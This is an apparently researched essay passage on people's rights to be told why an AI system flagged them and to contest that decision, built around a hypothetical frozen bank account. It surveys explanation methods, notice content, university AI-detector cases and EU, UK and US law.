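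### Kaminski and Urban's case for an individual right

Citron wrote about government agencies, but Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, cover companies too. They argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulating AI systems as a whole. AI now helps to make important decisions, from university admissions to loans, and they consider the right to challenge such decisions a core part of the rule of law. US proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, which give the affected person no way to object. Kaminski and Urban think a right to object is workable because the law already provides comparable rights, such as the right to dispute a credit card charge or, under European data protection law, to contest an automated decision.

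They sort the possible designs along two axes. The first runs from rules, such as "reply within ten days", to standards, such as "reply within a reasonable time". The second runs from procedure to substance. A law might guarantee Owen only a hearing, or it might also define a wrongful freeze and specify what he gets if he proves one. Combining the axes gives four archetypes. A procedural standard would leave a bank the most room to offer him a hearing that changes nothing, though a rigid rule may fit unusual cases badly.

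People need an individual right to contest even if system-wide audits improve, though this is the step in the argument most open to attack. In the earlier example, an audit of 400 unappealed flags would let the service estimate its error rate but leave about 7,800 innocent people flagged. An individual right alone would also fail most of them, because few people use one. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, which might suit people who won't complain alone or whose complaint is about the rule itself.

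### Cheats, tip-offs, costs and private companies

Under the one-click procedure in the earlier example, 4,750 offenders would also appeal. Reviewers who wrongly grant 10% of those appeals would free 475 offenders, but they would clear about 4,800 innocent people. The procedure does more good than harm unless a freed offender causes more than ten times as much harm as a wrongful flag causes an innocent person.

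Appeals that offenders file just to buy time are a bigger danger, but only if filing one lifts the measure. If the hold stays in place during a fast review, a thief who appeals gains only a small chance that the reviewer makes a mistake.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives some reason for caution about punishing hopeless appeals. In its mathematical model, a firm audits applicants to catch those who game its system, and some audits wrongly flag honest people. Auditing beyond the level that deters cheating only adds wrongful flags, and the harm to the wrongly accused rises steeply as penalties get harsher. Penalties for failed appeals would probably have a similar effect. In the original version of the example, nearly half of the people who appealed and lost were innocent.

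Notice can tip off a suspect, who may then move the money or destroy evidence. This is a good reason to hold a payment before writing to the customer, but a much weaker one for staying silent afterwards, since a money launderer whose card stops working can guess why. Secrecy is more useful when the suspect can't see the measure, as when investigators are watching an account they have left open, though even then it could have an end date. Citron accepts that national security may outweigh the need for advance notice for the US "No Fly" list, but wants courts to insist on proper notice in nearly all other cases.

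Review costs money, and Powell warned that in a welfare programme the deserving may pay for it. The cost of clearing one innocent person depends on what share of flagged people are innocent. Suppose each review costs £20 and reviewers recognise 80% of the innocent. If 51% of flagged people are innocent, as in the example, reviewing every flag costs about £49 for each innocent person cleared. If only 9% are innocent, it costs about £278. The objection about cost is therefore weakest for services whose flags are most often wrong. Those services may well be the ones that raise it, because they face the most appeals.

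Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a single challenge can save money in the long run by uncovering a systemic error. *Adaptable Due Process* (2020) argues that courts may need to reweigh the *Mathews* factors when circumstances change, for example after cuts to legal aid have left welfare recipients without lawyers. By the same logic, if AI makes it cheaper to gather and check documents, services should offer more review than they do now.

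Private companies owe nobody due process under the US Constitution, which restrains only the government. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that private entities hold significant power that the government doesn't regulate. A right to due process from companies therefore has to come from somewhere else, and legislatures can create one by statute, as Kaminski and Urban propose. The moral case for the right is the same for companies as for governments, since a frozen account does Owen the same harm whether a bank or a ministry froze it.

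Companies have some reasons of their own to listen. A moderation professional quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) says users will undermine even a very effective process if they don't believe its outcomes are fair. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* accepts that in-house appeals can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can't give the company public authority for the rules it enforces. Self-interest is also a weak motive in a case like Owen's, because a bank loses very little when one piano tuner leaves, and may not think keeping him is worth the cost of a review.

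## What a flagged person must be told to answer the charge

Suppose Owen's bank does decide to hear him. It writes: "We have restricted your account after reviewing recent activity." He can reply that he has done nothing wrong, but a money launderer would reply the same way. Owen needs to send evidence that a guilty customer would find hard to produce, and he can't know what that is until the bank tells him more.

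### Four things a notice can give

A statement of reasons can contain the rule, the alleged facts, the evidence, and an explanation of how the model reached its output. In one version of Owen's case, the bank's file also contains two fraud reports about a different O. Tranter.

| Content | What the bank writes | What Owen can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Customers must not pass on stolen money | That he hasn't |
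| The alleged facts | The £6,400 you received on Friday was stolen, and you sent £6,000 of it on for the thief | That it paid for his van and the £6,000 went to a letting agent, with the receipt and the lease |
| The evidence | Both payment records and two fraud reports, with names and addresses | That he has never lived at the address in the reports |
| The model's workings | The share of the money you sent on within a day added most to your score | That he did send it |

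Knowing the alleged facts helps Owen most, because he had the receipt all along and only needed to know that the van money was the problem. The evidence matters when the file is wrong. If it confuses him with a namesake who has a fraud record, he would never guess that without seeing it. He also needs to know the rule, because if the bank froze the account under a rule against forwarding more than £5,000 within a day, the receipt is irrelevant and he should be arguing about the rule.

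A bank can only disclose what it kept. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the organisation never recorded. If the bank stored only the score of 0.83, it couldn't tell Owen about the namesake.

### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers who try to make AI systems explainable have mostly worked on the model's workings. One of their favourite methods is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of the form "had X been different, we would not have flagged you". Say the bank's model is this formula:

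score = 0.13 + 0.15N + 0.15R + 0.32S + 0.05F

N is 1 if the payer is new to the customer, R is 1 if the recipient is new, S is the share of the incoming money that the customer sends on within a day, and F is the number of fraud reports on file. Owen has N = 1, R = 1, S = 6,000/6,400 = 0.9375 and F = 2, which gives 0.13 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.83. The bank flags anything above 0.80. A program finds counterfactuals by changing the inputs, running the model again and keeping the changes that bring the score down to 0.80 or below. It would find several:

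- Had you sent on £5,400 or less, your score would have been at most 0.80.
- Had you dealt with the payer before, it would have been 0.68.
- Had your file held one fraud report and not two, it would have been 0.78.

All of these are true, but only the last one alerts Owen to the namesake. A program that looks for the smallest change might well pick the first, since £600 is a small part of the payment. (It depends on how the program compares a change in pounds with a change in the number of reports, and there is no obviously right way to do that.)

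Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the case for this method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In a passage that Huang and Grote quote, they wrote that counterfactuals can give people valuable information for exercising their right to contest. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To contest a decision, a person needs to know which factors it depended on.
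2. A true counterfactual names such a factor, because changing it would have changed the decision.
3. A layperson can understand a counterfactual, and an organisation can produce one cheaply without revealing how its model works inside.
4. A person who knows the factor can recognise when the decision rests on a mistake or on something illegitimate.
5. So counterfactuals give people what they need to contest decisions.

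Much of the argument's appeal comes from the third premise, which would answer both companies that want secrecy and critics who think explanations are too hard for ordinary people. But the argument depends most on the fourth premise. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Selbst and Barocas gave the most detailed account of it in 2018, arguing that an explanation exposes an error when it clashes with human intuition.

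### An error, but perhaps someone else's

Freiesleben and colleagues argue against the fourth premise. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a public data set of 1,000 German borrowers. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 1,382. This clashes with the intuitions that near-identical applications should get the same answer and that asking for more money shouldn't help.

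If two applications deserve the same answer and get different ones, one answer is wrong, but it may not be the one the applicant is contesting. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an artificial lender. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender should accept anyone at 0.5 or above. Its faulty model instead accepts those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is rejected and learns that she would have been accepted at 0.26. Applicants at both values should be rejected, so the error she has found is the model's acceptance of people at 0.26, and her own rejection was correct.

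A decision is "somewhere contestable" if there is a wrong decision within a set distance of the person's case. A counterfactual, even combined with a correct intuition, provably establishes no more than this. The same is true of Anchors, a popular method that looks for conditions that all but settle the decision. LIME, another popular method, approximates the model near one person's case with a simple weighted sum. It establishes only "somewhere inaccuracy", a weaker finding that a probability estimate is off nearby, though every decision may still be right.

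This objection is hard to dispute logically, but it weakens the original argument less than it may seem, because Wachter and colleagues said only that counterfactuals could be helpful, not that they prove a decision wrong. The lending example is also an illustration rather than a measurement, since the team searched all the rejected applicants for the one closest to acceptance. Their tree was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of borrowers were good, so a lender that approved everyone would have been right more often. Someone rejected by such a model could reasonably ask for a new review.

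Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to disclose other things: the recorded inputs, how many equally good models disagree, and the results of what-if queries, in which the person runs the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. Owen could enter zero fraud reports and get a score of 0.73. If he can also prove that the reports aren't about him, the bank has to reverse the freeze or doubt its own model.

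They also want people to be able to submit evidence that the model never considered, such as Owen's receipt. They support this with a theorem that ideal predictions make no more mistakes on average when they use more information. If every mistake counts equally, this is guaranteed only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.80 flags 100 customers who each have an 82% chance of being guilty, and so makes about 18 mistakes. New evidence splits them into 50 customers at 79% and 50 at 85%. The bank clears the first 50, most of whom are guilty, and its mistakes rise to about 47. The evidence was still worth having if a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a missed offender, which is what a threshold of 0.80 implies. The theorem holds when mistakes are weighted this way, so it still supports reading the receipt.

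### Who picks the counterfactual

Huang and Grote are more worried about who chooses the explanation. In one of their examples, an employer's model turns down a man named Kenji. It would have accepted him with one more year of experience, and it would also have accepted him if he were white. The employer can truthfully tell him the first and leave out the second, which is the one that gives him grounds to demand a reversal. Huang and Grote call the existence of several true counterfactuals the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. (Freiesleben and colleagues use the same name for something else, the many equally accurate models that disagree about a person.)

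Sending a flagged person every relevant counterfactual isn't practical. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check combinations of changes as well as single ones. That makes 7 counterfactuals for three suspect features and 1,023 for ten, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

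Even knowing what would have changed a decision may not be enough to contest it. Kyle Behm, an American who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after scoring badly on personality tests. To challenge the rejections, he needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview, but he also had to connect his score to his disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had reports from past jobs to show this, but another applicant given the same explanation could lack such evidence.

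Huang and Grote propose letting people run several queries of their own on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier disputes. They compare this to a doctor asking questions about a headache, because the patient knows the facts of their own life but not which ones matter.

Both papers argue against relying on a single counterfactual chosen by the organisation, and both want people to be able to see their data and query the model. They differ on what the information has to achieve. Huang and Grote ask for enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for grounds to reverse the decision. The applicant who should have asked for 38 more probably has enough for a review but not for a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues could reply that most models make errors somewhere, so almost anyone could trigger a review this way.

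The papers also differ on whether the organisation wants to get the decision right. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that it and the flagged person both do, and leave open who would supply the evidence if either doesn't. Huang and Grote assume that the organisation may prefer to hide its mistakes, which seems the safer assumption for a bank that loses little by freezing the wrong account. Neither paper tested its proposals on people who had been flagged, so nobody knows yet whether a set of queries and a case worker would help Owen more than a letter that plainly states what the bank thinks he did.

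### Reasons that refer to a rule

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, argue that people need a justification as well as an explanation. A bank that says it refused a loan partly because of the applicant's age has explained the decision. It has justified the decision only if it can show that using age this way fits its policy and the law, for instance because the loan has to end before the applicant retires. (Huang and Grote use "justification" differently, for the case for using a model at all.)

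The bank can explain Owen's score by telling him, "You sent on most of the money within a day." To justify the freeze, it would also have to say that its terms allow a freeze on reasonable suspicion of handling stolen money, and why a quick payment to a letting agent is suspicious enough. Having to give that reason might lead someone at the bank to notice that the payment isn't suspicious enough.

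Dignum and colleagues want to organise the challenge as a formal dialogue. The bank asserts that the freeze should stand. If Owen denies this, the bank must give a reason. He can then dispute the facts behind that reason or offer a stronger reason of his own. He could say that the record is wrong, that the bank misapplied the rule, or that it treated someone just like him differently. The dialogue ends when one side has nothing strong enough to add.

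The scheme makes the bank give the first reason, which is attractive. But it generally ranks claims drawn from the system's own input data as the strongest, unless the other side can show that the data are wrong. A host who never let out their home, but has no document to show it, could be telling the truth and still run out of arguments. The proposal needs a rule about who has to prove what, but the paper leaves most such matters to the institution and its context.

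### When the only evidence is a score

Universities that use AI-writing detectors may find it hard to tell a flagged student enough to answer the charge, because the detector may supply only a score. Turnitin, a company known for its plagiarism checker, added an AI detector in 2023. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University whose essay came back with 84% of the text highlighted as AI-written. He asked for more evidence, and the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

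That student knew the rule and the allegation, but he could not dispute the evidence, because it was a percentage that didn't show when or how he was supposed to have cheated. A counterfactual, such as that more varied sentences would have lowered the score, would hardly have helped, because it would not have proved that he wrote the ones he handed in. He ended up producing dozens of pages to show his innocence. The university told Bergin that it immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents that Bergin's broadcaster obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. At the University of Melbourne, the student union's advice service told Farrago, the union's magazine, that many allegations after the 2023 rollout seemed to rest solely on the score.

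In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York court annulled a university's finding against a first-year student and ordered it to clear his record. Turnitin had given his essay an AI score of 100%, but two other detectors his parents used put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The court ruled for him because the professor who reported him had later written an email undermining the accusation, the university had denied him an adviser and ignored the other detectors' results, and the same official had decided both the case and the appeal. The court didn't say whether AI detectors work or whether the student had used AI. The ruling will therefore help students whose universities handle cases badly, but it may do little for a student whose university follows proper procedure and has only a score as evidence.

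In England and Wales, students can take complaints to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* on AI comes close to the fuller notice that Owen needs. A university should tell the student in writing what they may have done, which rule it would break and why the university suspects them, and should hand over all the relevant evidence, including detector reports. It is also good practice to identify the part of the work that raised the suspicion. The university has to prove the charge.

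The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* case summaries show what happens when universities leave out some of this. One panel compared a student's essay with their earlier work but didn't share all the comparison material, so the student couldn't comment on the differences. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. Another university shared none of its evidence before an oral examination about the work, and the OIA upheld that complaint too. In a third case, the OIA accepted the finding of collusion but not the finding about AI, because the university hadn't shown what led it to conclude that AI was involved. The cases were selected, and each university made other mistakes, so the cases can't show how often disclosure changes the result.

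Invented references are much better evidence than a score, since anyone can look them up. They also give an innocent student something definite to answer. In another case, a student accused over fake references supplied what they said were the correct sources, along with earlier drafts. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns that it hadn't explained why this evidence didn't persuade it. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. But references don't always settle the matter. Cursor, a Dutch university's news site, reports in *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) that the Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations, but not two others. If using AI isn't always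 fraud, a notice also has to explain why this use was a violation.

A university that has only a score should probably treat it as a reason to look for checkable evidence, and drop the case if it finds none. Otherwise the result depends on whether the student happened to save their drafts.

### What organisations can reasonably keep secret

Organisations have three main reasons for telling flagged people less: offenders could use the information to avoid detection, the model may be a trade secret, and the evidence may come from an informant. (The risk of tipping off a suspect too early mostly affects when to send a notice, not what to put in it.)

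Secrecy appears to greatly reduce challengers' chances of success, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference, and all four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost. Stewart warns that the gap in success rates probably doesn't measure the effect of access, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Another problem is that, in borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do.

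The worry about evasion is justified for details of how the model works. If the bank tells a thief that sending on £5,400 would have kept the score at 0.80, the thief will send £5,400 next time. What-if queries reveal even more. The bank's formula contains five unknown numbers, so a thief could work out all of it from five well-chosen queries that return exact scores. Stewart suggests a limit of 50 queries and argues that complex models are much harder to map, but that limit wouldn't protect a formula this simple. For fraud detection, though, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives, which makes more sense.

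But someone who has just passed on £6,000 of stolen money learns almost nothing from a letter accusing them of it, while Owen learns from the same letter which receipt to look for. The risk of helping criminals evade detection is a better reason to withhold evidence that would reveal how the bank detects fraud, which is the information Owen needs least. If the bank linked two accounts because the same phone had logged in to both, it can tell the customer that it believes they control the other account without mentioning the phone.

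A company may have a legitimate trade-secret interest in its code and weights, but not in a customer's own record or the accusation against them. People can also learn something about a model by testing it, without seeing its code or weights. Stewart imagines a 58-year-old applicant named Maria whose hiring score is 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. She still doesn't know how the model works, but the employer now has that increase to explain. A dishonest company could make the test version behave better than the real one, much as carmakers cheated in emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether an organisation should automate a decision if it can't give people the means to contest it.

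Deciding what to tell a flagged person is hardest when the flag came from an informant. Suppose a former business partner called the bank and claimed that Owen didn't own the van he sold. The bank can protect the caller and still send Owen a summary: "We have information that you did not own the van you sold on Friday." Owen can answer that with the purchase papers, without knowing who called. But if the caller made the story up out of spite, the caller's name may be Owen's best defence. A reviewer who knows the name could ask Owen whether anyone has a reason to harm him, and see whether he mentions the partner.

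Showing the evidence only to a reviewer is a poor substitute for giving the flagged person a summary. The reviewer can check that the two fraud reports exist and contain what the bank claims, but has no particular reason to suspect that they concern a different O. Tranter. Owen would see it at once from the address. If the bank can't show him the reports, it should at least tell him when and where the alleged frauds took place, so he can say he was never there.

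## Legal rights to an explanation and a challenge

Owen's bank could send him the full accusation, or send one vague sentence and wait for him to give up. The law may require it to say more than that, depending on where he lives, what kind of organisation flagged him and how much a person was involved in the decision.

### The European rule on fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when an organisation in the EU handles someone's personal data, whatever that person's nationality. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to freeze someone's bank account almost certainly qualifies, but a platform's decision to show one post to fewer people probably doesn't.

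The article allows such decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which Article 22 doesn't list. The regulation's preamble gives monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law might authorise. So a bank that relies on a fraud-monitoring statute may have to give its customer less protection than one that relies on the contract.

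Under Article 15, anyone may ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, free of charge. If the organisation has taken a solely automated decision about them, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decision's significance and expected consequences. Owen lost his workshop within nine days, but an organisation normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

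The easiest way for an organisation to avoid Article 22 is to involve a person in the decision. If an analyst really examined Owen's case on Friday night, the decision wasn't solely automated, and he has no right to contest it under that article. He can still ask for his data, including the two fraud reports, and Article 16 entitles him to have false data corrected. That would fix the confusion with his namesake, but it wouldn't help if the data were all accurate and the conclusion drawn from them was wrong.

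### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after seeing their SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it answered in general terms and kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

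The Court disagreed. It held that calculating a probability about a person is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with them. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also reasoned that if SCHUFA had made no decision, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA produced the score.

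Owen's bank calculates its own score, so his case isn't quite the same, but the reasoning seems to apply. Suppose the bank's analysts confirm 995 of every 1,000 flags, spending about 20 seconds on each. The bank would struggle to argue that the analysts make the decision and the classifier only advises them. If the analysts phoned each customer and overturned 200 of every 1,000 flags, the bank would have a good argument. Owen doesn't know how many flags the analysts confirm or how long they spend on each, so he would probably need a regulator or a court to obtain those figures.

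The ruling might also apply to the operator of a shared blacklist, if its markers almost always lead banks to turn people away. That would depend on how a marker was entered, because a marker that an investigator added after looking into the case isn't the product of automated processing alone.

### What the explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's creditworthiness too low. An Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the rating, or at least a sufficient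 reason for withholding it. The customer then had to go to a second court to get that ruling enforced, and the second court asked exactly what the company had to do.

The answer was that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Owen's bank therefore couldn't comply by sending him a leaflet on how credit scoring generally works, or by sending him only its formula.

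The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the bank could choose a harmless one. But the ruling also requires the bank to tell Owen which data it used, which is more useful to him because the bank can't leave out the fraud reports, even if its counterfactual is about sending on £5,400.

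A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't deny access automatically whenever a trade secret is involved. This is a sensible response to companies that use secrecy as a blanket excuse, but it's slow, because no judge sees the information until the person has complained.

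### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws, would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, includes the Commission's wording. Under this wording, an organisation could still make a significant decision by solely automated means only in the three situations allowed now, but the contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

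The rewrite thus turns a right into a conditional permission. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. That may overstate the effect of the new wording, since a decision outside the three situations would still be unlawful.

The change to the contract exception matters more. "Necessary" usually means that no less intrusive method would do the job. A bank can plausibly argue that only a computer can screen millions of payments a night, but it is much harder to argue this about deciding whether to freeze the few hundred flagged accounts. Under the present text, a court could find Owen's freeze unlawful for that reason, and he could claim compensation. The Commission's text would remove that argument. It would not change the third paragraph, so he could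 still contest the freeze and ask for a human to intervene.

EU governments, which negotiate in the Council, have resisted the new phrasing but accepted much of the easier test. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from the Council's first compromise. In April, an explanatory note from the Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the next version kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But it also explained that the preamble would no longer require that only an automated process could have produced the decision. The preamble to the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), includes the same change. Courts use a preamble to interpret an article but can't let it override the article, so a bank that automated a decision its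 staff could easily have made would still be taking a risk.

On 21 October 2026 the governments' ambassadors agreed the Council's official position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the 179-page text is identical to the last compromise put to them. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises its changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies and mentions none to Article 22. The spring approach, which left the article's structure intact and softened the preamble, has therefore probably survived.

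None of this is law yet, and the present Article 22 applies until the institutions agree. The European Parliament needs its own position before it can start negotiating with the Council, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a German report, expects Parliament's position in February 2027 and notes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

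A less noticed part of the package could affect flagged people more. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse a request for data, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Owen wants his data so that he can get his account back, and a bank could call that another purpose. Under the Commission's preamble, people should also be as specific as possible, and very broad requests count as excessive, which is hard on someone who doesn't know what they are accused of. Owen would be much safer under the Council's February draft, which replaces the test of purpose with one of "abusive intention" that the organisation has to demonstrate. One example is a person who makes a request and then offers to withdraw it in return for some benefit.

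### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human was involved in the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a listed high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give them a right to have the decision reviewed or reversed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to the explanation.

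The list, in the act's Annex III, includes systems used in hiring, education, policing and migration. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so a claimant accused of fraud may be able to use Article 86. Another entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. Under this article, a bank therefore owes Owen an explanation if it refuses him a loan because an AI system predicts he won't repay it, but not if it freezes all his money because an AI system flags him as a criminal.

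Lawmakers had some reason to treat fraud detection leniently, because detailed explanations could help offenders. But Article 86 already lets other laws restrict the right to an explanation where necessary, so lawmakers could have dealt with that risk without denying it to every flagged customer.

It isn't clear when the right starts. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the changes in the AI Omnibus, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July 2026. The act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. An organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, while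 a claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Either reading is possible until a court rules.

Even if the claimant is right, the article will be hard to use for another year. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide about them is also postponed, and someone who doesn't know that an agency used AI has no reason to ask about it. The duty to keep the system's logs is postponed too.

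### Platforms and the people who work through them

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers every hosting service, however small, and applies whether or not the decision was fully automated. When a service removes or demotes a user's content, stops their payments or suspends their account because it thinks they have posted something illegal or broken its terms, it must give them a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or term it applied and how to appeal. This statement is close to the notice Owen needs from his bank.

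A service doesn't have to send reasons when the content is spam, meaning deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. This exception is sensible for actual spammers, but a small shop that a classifier mistakes for part of a spam network may get no reasons because of that mistake.

Article 20 requires online platforms, except small companies, to run a free complaints system and keep it open to the user for at least six months after the decision. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. A platform may close an account solely by automated means, but it may not decide a complaint that way, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. A person who approves hundreds of drafted rejections an hour might satisfy the wording, even if the review is worth little.

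Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses normally doesn't have to cover the platform's costs. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. The user can go to court at any stage.

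People who sell goods or services through a platform are also protected by the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. A platform must give a seller its reasons for a suspension by the time the suspension takes effect. To end the relationship altogether, it must normally give reasons 30 days in advance. The Commission's Omnibus would repeal the regulation, but the Council's February draft kept the regulation's rules on suspensions and internal complaints in force until the end of 2032, partly because other laws refer to them.

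One of those laws is the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, whether they are employed or self-employed. Suppose a delivery app's system flags a courier for possibly lending her account to someone else. Under the directive, only a human can decide to suspend her. The company must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and if she asks for a review, it must send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the company must correct it, also within two weeks, or compensate her if correction is no longer possible.

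These are the strongest rights in any of these laws because they combine early reasons, a human decision, a deadline and a remedy. But self-employed people who legally count as business users of the platform generally have to rely on the 2019 regulation for reasons and review. The directive also takes effect only through national law, which countries had to pass by 2 December 2026. If the courier's country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

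### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the UK version of Article 22. The new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, generally allow solely automated decisions, with safeguards. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

The safeguards apply to any significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Unlike those in the EU text, these safeguards don't depend on which of the three exceptions the organisation relies on, so a British bank can't offer its customer fewer of them by citing a law on fraud monitoring. But Owen can no longer argue that the bank had no right to automate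 the freeze.

The act also created a new legal ground for using personal data, a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that includes detecting and preventing crime, such as fraud. An organisation that relies on this ground does not have to do the usual weighing of its interests against the person's, but it may not take a significant decision by solely automated means. A bank that wants its classifier to freeze accounts without human involvement has to use another ground and do the weighing.

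Banks and customers will argue about what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. Under the act, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court gave it after Brexit. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* isn't binding on them either, for the same reason, so a British bank has more room to argue that an explanation with little detail is enough.

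An organisation can also hold back data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The exemption covers only the data that carries that risk. It might cover the bank's detection methods, but probably not the two fraud reports in Owen's file.

### Credit files and state laws in the United States

People in the United States have no general right to contest an automated decision. The oldest protections there depend on the purpose of the information, and they apply whether or not a computer made the decision.

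The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers consumer reports, which consumer reporting agencies compile and sell to lenders, employers, landlords and banks. If a business turns someone down because of such a report, it must send them an adverse-action notice naming the agency, stating that the agency didn't make the decision, and explaining their right to dispute the report and to request a free copy within 60 days. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and it must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify.

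That last rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. If the agency can't confirm that a fraud report concerns Owen, it must remove the report, even if he can't prove that it concerns somebody else. But the act doesn't treat a company's own experience with a customer as a consumer report, so a bank that freezes an account because of payments it saw itself doesn't have to give notice under the act.

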